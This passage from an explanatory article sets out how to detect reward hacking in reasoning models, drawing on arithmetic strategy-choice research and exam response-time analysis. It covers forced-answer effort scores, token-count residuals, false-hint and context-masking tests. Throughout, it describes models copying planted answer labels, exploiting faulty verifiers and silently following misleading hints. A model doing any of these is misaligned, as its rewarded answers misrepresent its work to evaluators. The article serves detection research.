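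The simulation first picks a strategy. It can retrieve an answer, count up from one, or count up from the larger number, and it favours whichever has been fast and accurate before. If it picks retrieval, it draws an answer at random in proportion to the strengths, so it draws 3 for 2 + 1 in 80% of attempts. It then compares the strength of that answer with a threshold called the confidence criterion. If the strength is above the criterion, the simulation states the answer. If not, it picks a strategy again, and repeats this until it has something to say. (In an earlier version, retrieval always came first and counting was the fallback.)

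A quick answer therefore depends separately on how strong the link is and how strict the criterion is. With a criterion of 0.5, a child would state 3 as soon as it came to mind, but the same child would count if the criterion were 0.9, even with the same knowledge.

*Individual Differences in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) uses this idea to explain the differences between three groups of children. Good students had strong links to the right answers and usually retrieved them. Perfectionists knew the answers about as well, but their criterion was so strict that they often counted anyway. Not-so-good students had weaker links and a looser criterion, so they stated more wrong answers from memory.

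Adults show a similar split. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) tested undergraduates in two experiments, sometimes letting them choose how to solve a problem and sometimes requiring them to answer from memory. Good retrievers could answer almost everything from memory. Perfectionists could also do this when required to, but did so much less often when they had a choice. Not-so-good retrievers produced fewer correct answers from memory in both conditions.

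If we only watched people working freely, we would mistake a perfectionist for someone who doesn't know the answers. A reasoning model can give the same misleading impression, as R1 did on the "New World Order" question. But a perfectionist child really does count, whereas nothing R1 wrote on that question seems to have affected its choice.

Siegler also warns that averaging over trials can hide a mixture of methods. For years researchers believed that six- and seven-year-olds nearly always add by counting up from the larger number, because their average solution times grew with the size of the smaller one. When Siegler asked children after each sum how they had done it, they reported this method only 36% of the time, and most used at least three methods. On the trials where they reported counting up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation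 in time. On the other trials it always accounted for less than 40%.

An average effort curve could mislead us in the same way. If the model settles some responses at the start and others at various later points, the average rises smoothly, and the model seems to work out every answer gradually. Siegler and Campbell point out in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures* that the same child may also change methods from one attempt to the next within a few minutes. Both findings are reasons to test a model many times on the same problem and to look at each run separately.

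### Why people have to be tested without a choice

People tend to retrieve the answers they know well and calculate the rest, so letting them choose freely gives a biased estimate of each method's accuracy. Suppose a child knows 6 out of 10 sums by heart. She retrieves those 6 and gets them all right, then counts for the other 4 and gets 3 right. Retrieval appears to be 100% accurate and counting 75%. But if she had to use one method for all 10, she would get 6 right by retrieval and 9 by counting. Counting is the more accurate method for her, but it looked worse because she used it only for the hard sums.

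Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, introduced the choice/no-choice method to remove this bias. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like, which shows when they use each method. In the no-choice conditions, they must use one given method on every problem, so the results show how well that method works.

In three experiments, people aged about 20 and about 70 multiplied numbers of several digits in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. In both age groups, the speed and accuracy of a method on a given problem best predicted how often people chose it, and people did better when they could choose a method than when they couldn't.

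The same bias affects comparisons of a model's short and long responses. If the model tends to write less on problems it finds easy, its short responses will be more accurate, but we can't infer from this what would happen if it wrote less on hard ones.

### When a problem only looks familiar

Siegler's model assumes that retrieval starts with a stored answer, but people also decide to search their memory when no answer is there. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's belief that they could retrieve an answer they haven't yet retrieved.

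In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter repeatedly showed people unfamiliar problems such as 23 × 27, so that they gradually learned some of the answers. Each time, before answering, people had 850 milliseconds to say whether they would retrieve the answer or calculate it. The deadline was meant to be too short for them to find the answer before deciding.

People mostly chose well, but their choices depended more on how often they had seen the parts of a problem than on whether they knew its answer. The researchers showed this by swapping the operation, for example asking people to add two numbers that they had practised multiplying. The participants did not know the answers to these new problems, yet they chose retrieval as often as they did for the original ones.

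Another possible explanation for that result is that people might have mistaken the new problem for the old one and begun to recall the old answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They made some problems familiar while mostly preventing people from finding the answers. On five of every seven showings of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen between retrieving and calculating.

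Half the problems used ordinary multiplication, and the other half used an invented operation whose answers nobody could know beforehand. People who chose to retrieve the answer had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and people who chose to calculate it had 20 seconds. A correct retrieval on time earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, which gave everyone a reason to risk retrieval.

People chose retrieval more often the more they had seen a problem, even if they had rarely answered it. At equal exposure times, the rarely answered problems and the normal ones did not differ in how often people chose retrieval, although people knew the answers to only about 10% of the rarely answered problems and 26% of the normal ones. This suggests that people were not relying on a glimpse of an answer, since they would then have kept choosing to calculate the rarely answered problems. The analysis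 covers 20 people in a laboratory game with a large bonus for speed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

Memory for word pairs gives similar results. In two experiments by Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, making the first word of a pair familiar raised people's feeling of knowing the second but did not help them recall it. Having people generate the second word themselves improved recall but did not raise the feeling. In a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, though, exposure to the answer also raised the feeling. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, propose that familiarity affects the feeling early, and that whatever fragments of the answer come to mind affect it later,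 provided that the question seemed familiar enough to be worth a search.

Anthropic's tracing study found a rough counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name switches that default off. If the model has learned little else about the person, it may then invent an answer. This evidence is about facts about people, so we don't know whether a familiar-looking mathematics problem has the same effect.

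False familiarity alone will seldom explain a flag from TRACE, because answers based on it are usually wrong and earn no reward. It matters more when we look at how much a model chooses to write. A model may stop early because the problem resembles one it has solved many times, so a short response doesn't show that it knew the answer.

### A three-part test for models

One way to check a flagged response, based on the choice/no-choice method, is to give the model the same problem under three conditions, always without the loophole. This means removing the answer if the prompt contained one, and scoring responses against the correct answer if the verifier was faulty.

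1. **Immediate answer.** End the reasoning before it begins and make the model answer at once.
2. **Full reasoning.** Tell the model to work through every step and to answer only at the end.
3. **Free choice.** Give the ordinary prompt and let the model write as much as it likes. Then cut each response at several points, as TRACE does, to find where the right answer first appears.

Each condition needs repeated runs, perhaps 20 or more, because one correct answer could be luck. Researchers have often asked models to answer immediately, as in the work of Lanham, Bentham, and Boppana and colleagues. Using all three conditions together to judge a suspected reward hack is a proposal adapted from research on people.

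Here is what each source of an early answer predicts:

| Source of the flagged answer | Immediate answer | Full reasoning | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | Usually right | Usually right | Right, and settled early |
| Recalled fact used in the method | Right if few steps remain | Usually right | Right once the remaining steps are done |
| Memorised item | Usually right | Usually right, though the steps may not lead to the answer | Right, and settled early |
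| Answer in the prompt | Usually wrong | Right only if the model can solve the problem | Right late, or not at all |
| Flaw in the verifier | Usually wrong, in a form that the verifier would accept | Wrong, or right until the last step | Wrong, in the same form |
| Guess | Right about as often as chance | Better than chance if the model can solve the problem | Changes from run to run, unless the model favours one option |

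In the cube problem with the planted "24," a model might answer 24 at once in 18 out of 20 runs when the label is removed. That model didn't need the label, so its early answer is no longer suspicious in itself. A second model might get 1 out of 20 right at once and 17 out of 20 with full reasoning. It can do the geometry but needs to write it out, so its early answer in the flagged response came from something else, probably the label. A third model might get 1 out of 20 right at once and only 2 out of 20 with full reasoning, usually answering 48. It can't solve the problem reliably.

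The free-choice runs also show how strong the flag is as evidence of the loophole. Suppose the flagged response already had the right answer when cut at 10%. Among the free-choice runs that ended with the right answer, let $r$ be the share that also had it at 10%. If a model using the loophole always has the answer by then, an early answer is $1/r$ times as likely when the model uses the loophole as when it works honestly. If $r$ is 0.95, the ratio is about 1.05 and the flag is almost no evidence, but if $r$ is 0.05, the ratio is 20. With only 20 runs, an $r$ of 0.05 comes from a single response, so anyone relying on the exact ratio needs many more runs.

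A capable model that copied the label anyway would pass all three conditions, so the early answer can't show whether the model copied. Showing that requires other evidence, such as a test with a false label.

The comparison with people is imperfect. In the experiments by Schunn and colleagues, 1.4 seconds was too short to multiply on paper, so a correct answer within that time almost certainly came from memory. An immediate answer from a model can also come from internal calculation, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Practised skill and memorised items therefore have nearly the same predictions in the table, and they can't be distinguished by results on the original problem alone.

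Full reasoning is also harder to enforce on a model than on a person. An experimenter can see whether someone is using a pencil, but a model told to write out every step will do so even if its answer was fixed beforehand, and then the condition measures nothing new. Cutting these responses short as well shows whether the writing made any difference. If the model already gives the right answer at the earliest cut, the full-reasoning runs are effectively more immediate answers.

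A model can keep a habit it learned from a loophole after the loophole is gone. Schunn and Reder (1998), in *Strategy Adaptivity and Individual Differences*, distinguish between people choosing retrieval because a particular problem looks familiar and choosing it because it has recently worked well on problems in general. A model trained with an answer at the top of every prompt could easily learn the general habit. It might then keep answering early once the answers are removed, and fail problems it could have solved with more writing. The 3-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained with planted answers did worse without them than the clean copy did. Either such a habit or a loss of skill could explain that result. Telling the model to work through the steps should help distinguish the two, since a model that has only picked up a bad habit ought to recover.

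A wrong immediate answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because cutting a model off puts it in an unusual position. In the smallest of the models that imitate R1, the probe predicted the final answer much better than forced answering did throughout the response. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the abrupt ending confuses small models. In two of the larger ones, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. A reviewer who relied on a single forced prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that a model needs to write out a problem, and so suspect a hack where there is none. Trying several wordings of the prompt reduces that risk, as does using a probe if the model's activations are available. It also helps to run the immediate condition on a few problems that the model certainly knows, such as 2 + 1, because failing those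 too would mean the fault is in the prompt.

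## Judging effort against the difficulty of the problem

The three-part test compares a flagged response with the same model's honest runs on the same problem. That takes dozens of runs per flag, so a detector screening thousands of responses needs a method that uses less compute. TRACE uses the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold for every problem.

### Why one threshold misleads

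Honest training also makes a model quicker. Suppose a model's average score is 0.45 before training, and it then learns enough geometry that its typical honest response scores 0.60. Most of its honest responses would then score above the old threshold of 0.45. Wang and colleagues did not see this happen. Their cleanly trained model's score stayed flat, while the hacking model's rose sharply. But their clean 3-billion-parameter model still failed most of its problems, so it had little chance to become quick.

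An average is an odd threshold even if the model never improves, because about half of the responses averaged will score above it unless the scores are lopsided. Honest scores also vary widely within a single collection of problems. Shen and colleagues cut a small model's reasoning at five points on 1,000 school word problems. The attempts were all honest, with no answer key in the prompt. The first correct forced answer came at the 10% cut on 113 problems, at the 75% cut on 345, and only after the full text on 211.

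Padding a response also raises its score, as the earlier cube example showed. If the answer is available after 100 tokens, the score is about 0.5 for a 200-token response and 0.9 for a 1,000-token one, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the longer response.

### Recalibrating the threshold or counting tokens

Wang and colleagues suggest a correction for padding, or overlong reasoning. They would run the model from before training and the trained model on a set of clean questions, ones believed to have no loopholes, and raise the threshold by about as much as the average score has risen. If the score has gone from 0.45 to 0.60, the threshold should rise by about 0.15. The same correction would adjust for honest gains in speed, since both padding and speed gains raise scores on clean questions. Shen and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for correct and incorrect responses and for responses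 of different lengths, but neither team tested its suggestion.

Both corrections depend on the clean questions being about as hard as the flagged one. If they are easier, honest answers to them will score high, the threshold will be too lenient, and the detector will miss hacks on hard problems. If they are harder, the detector will flag honest answers to easy problems.

Counting tokens deals with padding more directly. We measure how many tokens the model wrote before a forced answer succeeded, rather than what share of its text it needed, so the text after that point makes no difference. Shen and colleagues mention cuts at fixed token counts as future work, so this too is still a proposal. A useful measure also has to allow for the problem, because 100 tokens is a lot for 2 + 1 and very little for an olympiad problem. It has to allow for the model as well, because some models write tersely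 while others begin by restating the question.

### How exam security handles fast candidates

People who run high-stakes exams have the same difficulty. Candidates who have seen questions in advance (known as item preknowledge) answer them quickly and correctly, but so do very able candidates. *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Guo, 2008) therefore argues that an investigator must separate a person's working speed from the time the questions require.

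The model they use comes from van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*. In its simplest form,

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the time that person $i$ takes on question $j$. The time intensity $\beta_j$ is how much time the question demands, and $\tau_i$ is the person's speed. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else and follows a normal distribution around zero. Its spread can differ between questions. A question with a small spread takes a given person a predictable time, so an unusual time on it is better evidence.

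Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. Someone who works twice as fast as average has a $\tau$ that is higher by ln 2, about 0.69, so their expected time is half the usual on every question, long or short. Because a high $\tau$ subtracts the same amount from the expected log time on every question, it is not evidence of cheating.

The evidence is the residual, which is the observed $\ln T$ minus the expected value $\beta_j - \tau_i$. A large negative residual means the person answered this question much faster than expected from their pace on the other questions. Raw speed cannot show this because it also depends on the person's pace and the question's demands.

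Van der Linden and Guo tried the method on data from the GMAT, a business school admissions test, and on simulated cheating in an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Adaptive tests especially need such a correction because candidates answer different questions. A second version of the method also uses a candidate's right and wrong answers to help estimate their speed. Van der Linden (2009) sets out the general framework behind that version in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*. The framework models times and answers separately, then links them at a second level. This keeps the time a question demands distinct from its difficulty, since a long addition, for example, can take time without being hard.

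### The same 400 tokens from two models

We can apply the formula to language models by letting $T$ be the number of tokens a model writes before a forced answer succeeds. This is a proposal borrowed from human testing, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a problem has $\beta = 8$, a model has $\tau = 1$, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected value of $\ln T$ is 7, or about 1,100 tokens. In the flagged response, a forced answer succeeded after 400 tokens, and ln 400 is 5.99. The residual is

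$$5.99 - (8 - 1) = -1.01,$$

which is about two standard deviations below zero. If the errors are normal, only about 2% of honest responses would come out that quick.

A faster model with $\tau = 2$ has an expected log token count of 6, or about 403 tokens, so the same 400 tokens leave a residual of almost zero. On an easier problem with $\beta = 5$, we would expect the slower model to need only about 55 tokens, so taking 400 would be unusually slow.

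In the earlier example with 950 honest responses and 50 hacks, a cut-off at two standard deviations would reduce the number of false alarms from 95 or 380 to about 22. If it still caught every hack, about three in ten flags would be false. These figures assume that we know $\beta$ and $\tau$ well and that the errors are normal, and neither is guaranteed.

Both quantities need data from outside the flagged response. An evaluator could estimate $\beta$ by having several models solve a version of the problem without the suspected loophole, and $\tau$ by having the flagged model solve many other clean problems. Comparing the model with others can reveal a memorised problem, which reruns of the same model would miss because it would answer quickly every time. This fails if all the models memorised the problem, which is a real possibility with a public benchmark.

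A single speed $\tau$ for each model may be too crude. A model with a lot of practice in geometry could have $\tau = 2$ there and $\tau = 1$ elsewhere, and an overall average would make its honest geometry solutions look suspicious. Estimating $\tau$ separately for each subject would help, provided there are enough clean problems in each.

The token count also needs some care:

- The gap between cuts limits its precision. If we cut a 1,000-token response at every 10%, we know $T$ only to within 100 tokens.
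- Forced answers can be right at one cut and wrong at a later one. When Shen and colleagues left a correct answer key in the prompt, 80 of the 1,000 responses gave the right answer at the 10% cut and the wrong one at the end. It is safer to define $T$ as the point from which forced answers stay right.
- If the model is right before it writes anything, $T$ is zero and has no logarithm. Shen and colleagues' small model was right at once on 11.6% of problems without a key. For a strong model on easy questions the share could be much higher, and then the formula has little to work with.

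### How well does it catch people?

In one experiment, 93 undergraduates took a 25-question mathematics test from the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam. Sixty of them had first spent 20 minutes studying 12 of the questions, and 30 of those sixty also had the answers. Students who had studied the answers averaged 20 seconds on each of those 12 questions, while students who had seen nothing averaged 77. On the other questions, the students who had studied the answers were, if anything, slower, at 124 seconds against 98. Over the whole test, they averaged about 74 seconds a question against 88, a difference that could easily be mistaken for one in ability.

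Residuals separated the groups much better. For each answer, the researchers took the logarithm of the time and compared it with the times of uninformed students who had the same result on that question. They sorted the students into two clusters by these residuals. Among the 70 students with complete data, the method identified 44 of the 46 who had seen questions and flagged none of the other 24. Those 24 had also helped to set the baseline, which biases the false-alarm rate downward. Nearly two thirds of the students had seen questions, a share that would be rare in a real exam.

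The number of answers that counted as unusually fast depended heavily on the baseline. The informed students gave 720 answers to leaked questions. In the data, 521 answers were unusually fast compared with those of uninformed students, but only 57 were when the baseline included everyone, informed students among them.

Exam boards can rarely be sure that any group of candidates has not seen the questions beforehand. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* studied two licensure exams, using candidates from the early days of each exam to set the expected response times and then looking for quick, correct answers among later candidates. For language models, the nearest equivalent to the early candidates is a model whose training ended before the problem appeared.

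A wrong baseline can also make competence look like cheating. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019) acknowledges that its method attributes any departure from the expected pattern to test-takers having seen questions in advance, even if the real cause is that the test measures more than one ability. A model that is unusually good at one kind of problem could depart from the pattern in the same way. The paper recommends checking the baseline on older data with no leaked questions.

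*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) looked for leaked questions using only the answers, without response times. Once a question leaks, it becomes easier, it separates strong candidates from weak ones less sharply, and the same people tend to get all the leaked questions right. In a simulated 80-question exam where 10% of candidates knew 11 questions, combining the three signs caught all the leaked questions with a specificity of 0.95, which would mean three or four false alarms among the 69 clean ones. An evaluator with results from many models could look for the same signs, such as a hard problem that weak models solve as often as strong ones.

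### Quick guesses

People also answer quickly when they have given up on a question or are running out of time. *Testing for Aberrant Behavior in Response Time Modeling*, a Law School Admission Council report, contrasts this rapid guessing with preknowledge of the test questions. Rapid guessing produces a run of very short response times, often at the end of a timed test, whereas preknowledge can show up as a quick, correct answer to a difficult question.

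Accuracy helps to tell attempts to solve a question from rapid guesses. *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data* models each answer as one or the other. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, while the chance that a guess is right is fixed for each question, whoever is answering. Guesses also have their own distribution of response times.

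This distinction is easy to miss with language models, because detectors like TRACE were tested only on responses that earned the reward. Suppose a model guesses on 100 four-option questions and gets 25 right. Viewed alone, those 25 quick, correct answers look the same as leaked ones. The 75 wrong answers show that the model was guessing, so a reviewer should also count the runs that earned no reward.

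### Does a model's reasoning grow with difficulty?

The formula is useful only if problems make fairly consistent demands on different models. The best-known evidence comes from Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues' *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), which compared people's response times with the number of tokens in reasoning models' reasoning on the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the study used seven types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

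Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlates with the time people take at 0.97 across types of task and at 0.57, on average, among problems of the same type. The first figure is based on a handful of task averages. The second means that human times account for about a third of the variation in reasoning length (0.57 squared is 0.32). That relation is real, but individual responses still vary a lot around it.

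Question length may explain part of such correlations, since longer questions take people more time to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on finding the most likely explanation, and found that question length correlated at 0.67 with human response time. The study therefore removed the effect of question length from both measures, and the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B remained clear.

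In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) doubt that the correlation reflects work at all. They varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B wrote, in one condition allowing none, and found little effect on its accuracy in five of six tasks. In a comparison of 12 problems, the model also wrote about as much for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums. They suggest that models write more on harder problems because harder problems have longer solutions in the training data, and that models don't need the extra text.

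Hu and Wang got a different result on the arithmetic with a larger set of 168 problems. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, for instance with and without carrying, and GPT-OSS wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when sums appeared as digits but not when they appeared in words. The token counts of the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed the same pattern, which a fixed habit of writing long answers would be unlikely to produce.

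These results are compatible. A model can write more on harder problems without needing to, and Vankov and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that this happens often. A model that reads a planted answer could therefore still write long responses to hard problems and short ones to easy problems, so $T$ should count the tokens before a forced answer succeeds, not the length of the whole response. There is less evidence on whether this count rises with difficulty, but the existing evidence suggests that it does. Lanham and colleagues found that answers settled later on harder sums, and Boppana and colleagues found that R1's answers settled later on graduate-level questions than on general knowledge.

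Failed attempts can also distort the baseline. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and found that on the grid puzzles the models' wrong responses were much longer than their right ones. The average gap in log length was 0.78, which makes a wrong response about 2.2 times as long. People showed almost no overall difference, and when they attempted the same puzzle, those who solved it had spent longer on it. The models' gap could partly reflect harder puzzles, but it remained in a comparison of different models on the same puzzle. (Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data cannot show how one model's successes and failures compare.)

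Flagged responses have earned the reward, so their effort should be compared with that of other correct responses. If the baseline also includes wrong responses, the long failures raise the expected effort and make ordinary successes look suspiciously quick.

### When effort ignores difficulty

A model that reads the answer off a label does about the same amount of work on every problem. An honest model, however fast, should need more on harder ones. Effort that does not change with difficulty might therefore be a better sign of hacking than low effort. This table shows the idea with the formula from above and an invented label reader that always needs 20 tokens:

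| Time the problem demands | Honest model, $\tau = 1$ | Faster honest model, $\tau = 2$ | Label reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 5$ | 55 tokens | 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
| $\beta = 6$ | 148 tokens | 55 tokens | 20 tokens |
| $\beta = 7$ | 403 tokens | 148 tokens | 20 tokens |
| $\beta = 8$ | 1,097 tokens | 403 tokens | 20 tokens |

On the easiest problem, the faster honest model and the label reader are identical. Only the harder problems separate them.

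Exam data gives some support for this. *Expanding the Lognormal Response Time (LNRT) model to detect test malpractice*, an article by the professional exam company PSI, describes data from a test whose questions many candidates had already seen. The most sensitive measure was how far the pattern of a candidate's response times departed from the time demands of the questions, and overall speed was less sensitive. PSI doesn't give error rates for that comparison, so we can't say how much better the pattern would do in practice.

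Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly as a detector for language models, but two published results fit it. With the answer key in the prompt, Shen and colleagues' model gave the right answer before writing any reasoning on 998 of the 1,000 problems. Without the key, it had got 218 of the same problems wrong, so at least 216 of those immediate right answers were to problems it had failed.

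In the other test, Wang and colleagues planted answers only in olympiad problems. Once the model had learned to use them, TRACE scores fell into two groups. The olympiad problems with planted answers were in the low-effort group, though they should have needed the most work. The team sorted the responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the number at the head of the problem. This worked without a fixed threshold. Without a loophole, though, the same procedure would probably have separated easy problems from hard ones, so the clusters are hard to interpret without checking which problems are in each.

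A flat relation can also occur without reward hacking. If all the problems are easy for the model, its effort will stay close to zero throughout. The test therefore needs problems hard enough that the model's effort rises on clean versions of them. Some training methods also weaken the relation. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response times was 0.34 for the distilled models and 0.64 for the models they imitated. Although these correlations use reasoning length rather than $T$, a distilled model with an irregular profile is not necessarily cheating.

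A slope also describes a set of responses, so it can't show whether a single flagged response was reward hacking. A model might work honestly on easy problems and read the label only when it gets stuck. Its effort would then rise with difficulty and suddenly drop, but a straight line fitted to all the points could look unremarkable. Plotting the residual for each problem would show the drop and whether the flagged response is part of it.

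Retrieval is the hardest innocent cause of low effort to rule out, because recalling a memorised answer takes no longer for a hard problem than for an easy one. Practice also reduces the extra time people need for larger sums. A model that has memorised a public benchmark could therefore have the same flat profile as the label reader in the table, with large negative residuals on the hardest problems. If the prompt contains a label, removing it should distinguish the two, because the model that memorised the answers will still be quick.

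## Removing or falsifying the suspected shortcut

A model that has memorised an answer and a model that reads it off a label can have the same effort profile, so a tester has to change the shortcut and see whether the result changes. In a counterfactual test, the tester keeps the problem the same and removes the suspected hint, replaces it with a wrong one, or scores the same response again with a corrected verifier. Researchers have tried all three on language models, mostly to label responses for evaluating detectors.

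Rescoring is the simplest test because it needs no new response. Suppose a model submitted −24 for the cube problem and the verifier, which accepts any negative number, accepted it. A corrected verifier rejects −24, which shows that the reward came from the flaw. It doesn't show that the model failed at the geometry, because the model may have counted 24 triangles and then added a minus sign. If the model submitted 24, the corrected verifier accepts it, however the model reached it.

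### Changing the label from 24 to 31

When the suspected hint is in the prompt, the tester has to rerun the model. For the cube problem, some runs should have no label and others should have "31." in place of "24." The false value should be one the model is unlikely to reach by mistake. An answer of 48 could be an honest mistake, as in the earlier example, and 25 could be an arithmetic slip, but no obvious error gives 31. If the model answers 31, the number almost certainly came from the label.

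| Usual answer with no label | Usual answer with "31." | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | The model can answer without the label, from skill or from memory |
| 24 | 31 | The model can answer without the label but follows it anyway |
| 48 | 31 | The model follows the label and shows no sign that it can solve the problem |
| 48 | 48 | The model ignores this label, so the original 24 may have had another source |

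The first row leaves some doubt about whether the model used the label in the flagged response. A model that can check a label quickly might accept 24 and reject 31, so it could still have used the label the first time.

As in the three-part test, each condition needs repeated runs, because a model that honestly solves the problem in 8 runs out of 10 will fail the other 2 for reasons unrelated to the label.

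A model that is able to solve a problem but follows the hint anyway can still answer correctly when the hint is removed, but answers incorrectly when the hint is false. Wang and colleagues used false hints to label their data, so they count such a model's responses as hacks.

The same issue affects a figure from the gradient-fingerprint study by Wang, Pham and colleagues, which counts a response as honest only if the model is right with both a correct and an incorrect hint. By that standard, a model trained with planted answers had a true accuracy of 5.7% in mathematics, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean prompts. Because the model must get the right answer despite a false hint, the 5.7% probably understates how many problems it could solve with no hint.

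### A tutor with an answer key

The tutor study by Shen and colleagues combines a wrong hint with a further test, in which the researchers keep the model's text and hide the hint. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model wrote a step-by-step explanation of each problem under three conditions:

- It saw only the question.
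- It also saw a teacher's note with the correct answer.
- It also saw a teacher's note with an answer that was too high by one.

The note told the model to use the answer only as private context and to write as if deriving it from the problem. A tutor that relied on the key was therefore partly following instructions. Nobody had trained it to exploit the key, so the study is informative mainly about the tests and less about how reward hacking develops.

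Shen and colleagues cut each explanation at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and made the model give one answer at each cut. Because the first cut is at 10%, the largest possible area under the curve is 0.900. They also made the model answer with no explanation, but that answer doesn't count towards the area.

The median area rose from 0.375 to 0.900 when the prompt contained the correct key. A detector like TRACE would have flagged nearly all of the responses written with the key.

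The team then took the text the model had written with the correct key, placed it after the question without the key, and forced answers at the same cuts, a method they call context masking. One problem asks how many 8-ounce bottles of sunscreen someone needs if she uses an ounce an hour for 4 hours a day over 8 days, and the answer is 4. With the key visible, the forced answer was 4 at every cut. With the key hidden, the forced answer was correct only when the text was complete.

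| Text and prompt | Right with no explanation | Right at the 10% cut | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and tested with the question only | 11.6% | 11.3% | 0.375 |
| Written and tested with the correct key | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.900 |
| Written with the correct key, tested with it hidden | 11.6% | 12.6% | 0.375 |

On 871 problems, the forced answer at the 10% cut was right when the key was visible and wrong when it was hidden, and the reverse never happened. Nearly all of the apparent lack of effort therefore came from leaving the key in the prompt.

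After masking, the average area was still slightly higher, by 0.021, for text written with the key, mostly because more of those explanations ended with the right answer. On the 746 problems where both explanations ended with the right answer, the difference was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.003), so there was no clear sign that the key had made the text reveal the answer earlier.

Accuracy fell from 0.782 with the question alone to 0.613 with the wrong key, showing that the tutor depended on the note. Of the 387 wrong responses, 272 ended with the number in the note, 113 with some other wrong number, and 2 with no answer the program could read.

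### Available, used, or written down

Shen and colleagues separate three claims that could be confused when looking at a single effort curve. The first is that the answer was available to the model, which is established by the forced answers with the key visible. The second is that the key changed the model's final answer, which requires a wrong key to show. The third is that the written text itself carried the answer early, which can only be tested with the key hidden. Their results strongly support the first two claims but give little support to the third.

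The model does not always end up using an answer that is available to it. With the wrong key in the prompt, forced answers at the 10% cut were right on only 5.1% of problems, but 61.3% of the full explanations ended correctly, so the tutor often worked its way to the right answer despite the key. With the correct key, 109 explanations still ended with a wrong answer.

This matters for TRACE, which leaves the hint in the prompt when it forces answers. If the prompt plainly states the answer, any model that can read it may score high, whether or not it would have used the hint in a full response. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had this problem. It measured how soon forced answers matched the model's final answer on 50 GSM8K problems, with and without a line giving the answer. The median match came 3% of the way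 through the reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. The masking results suggest that much of that gap came from the hint being visible during the test.

The objection is weaker for the disguised labels that Wang and colleagues planted. Their cleanly trained model saw the same labels and still needed most of its reasoning, so a model had to learn what the number meant before it could use it as a shortcut. A high TRACE score is therefore better evidence of a learned shortcut when the label is disguised than when it is obvious.

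To apply masking to the cube problem, a tester would delete the label "24." from the prompt, keep the flagged text, and force an answer at the 10% cut. If the model no longer answers 24, the label was supplying the early answer. If it still answers 24, the answer came from the text so far or from the model's own ability or memory. Forcing an answer with both the label and the text removed helps to distinguish these possibilities.

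### Text written under a false hint

Masking can miss a hint that influences the reasoning gradually. Shen and colleagues hid the key only for text written with the correct answer, which honest work would also reach. A false hint makes the influence easier to see because honest work should lead to a different answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had already tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that always favoured a wrong option. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they took a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

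The model chose the hinted option more often as more of the text was moved. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also changed how the model reasoned. When a hint was present, the model used the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often. So a hint can influence the whole argument without the answer appearing early in the text.

That influence may show up earlier or later depending on the kind of hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) applied the same procedure to 40 responses from the same model. When the hint was fabricated medical evidence, the text made the wrong answer at least 50% likely at a median of about 35% of the way through. When the hint simply stated the wrong answer, this happened 72% of the way through. The study had no matching set of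 honest responses, so the later figure may partly reflect when the model normally settles on an answer. Still, a bare answer like the "24." label is likely to affect the text late, and a late rise in the answer's probability looks much like honest work.

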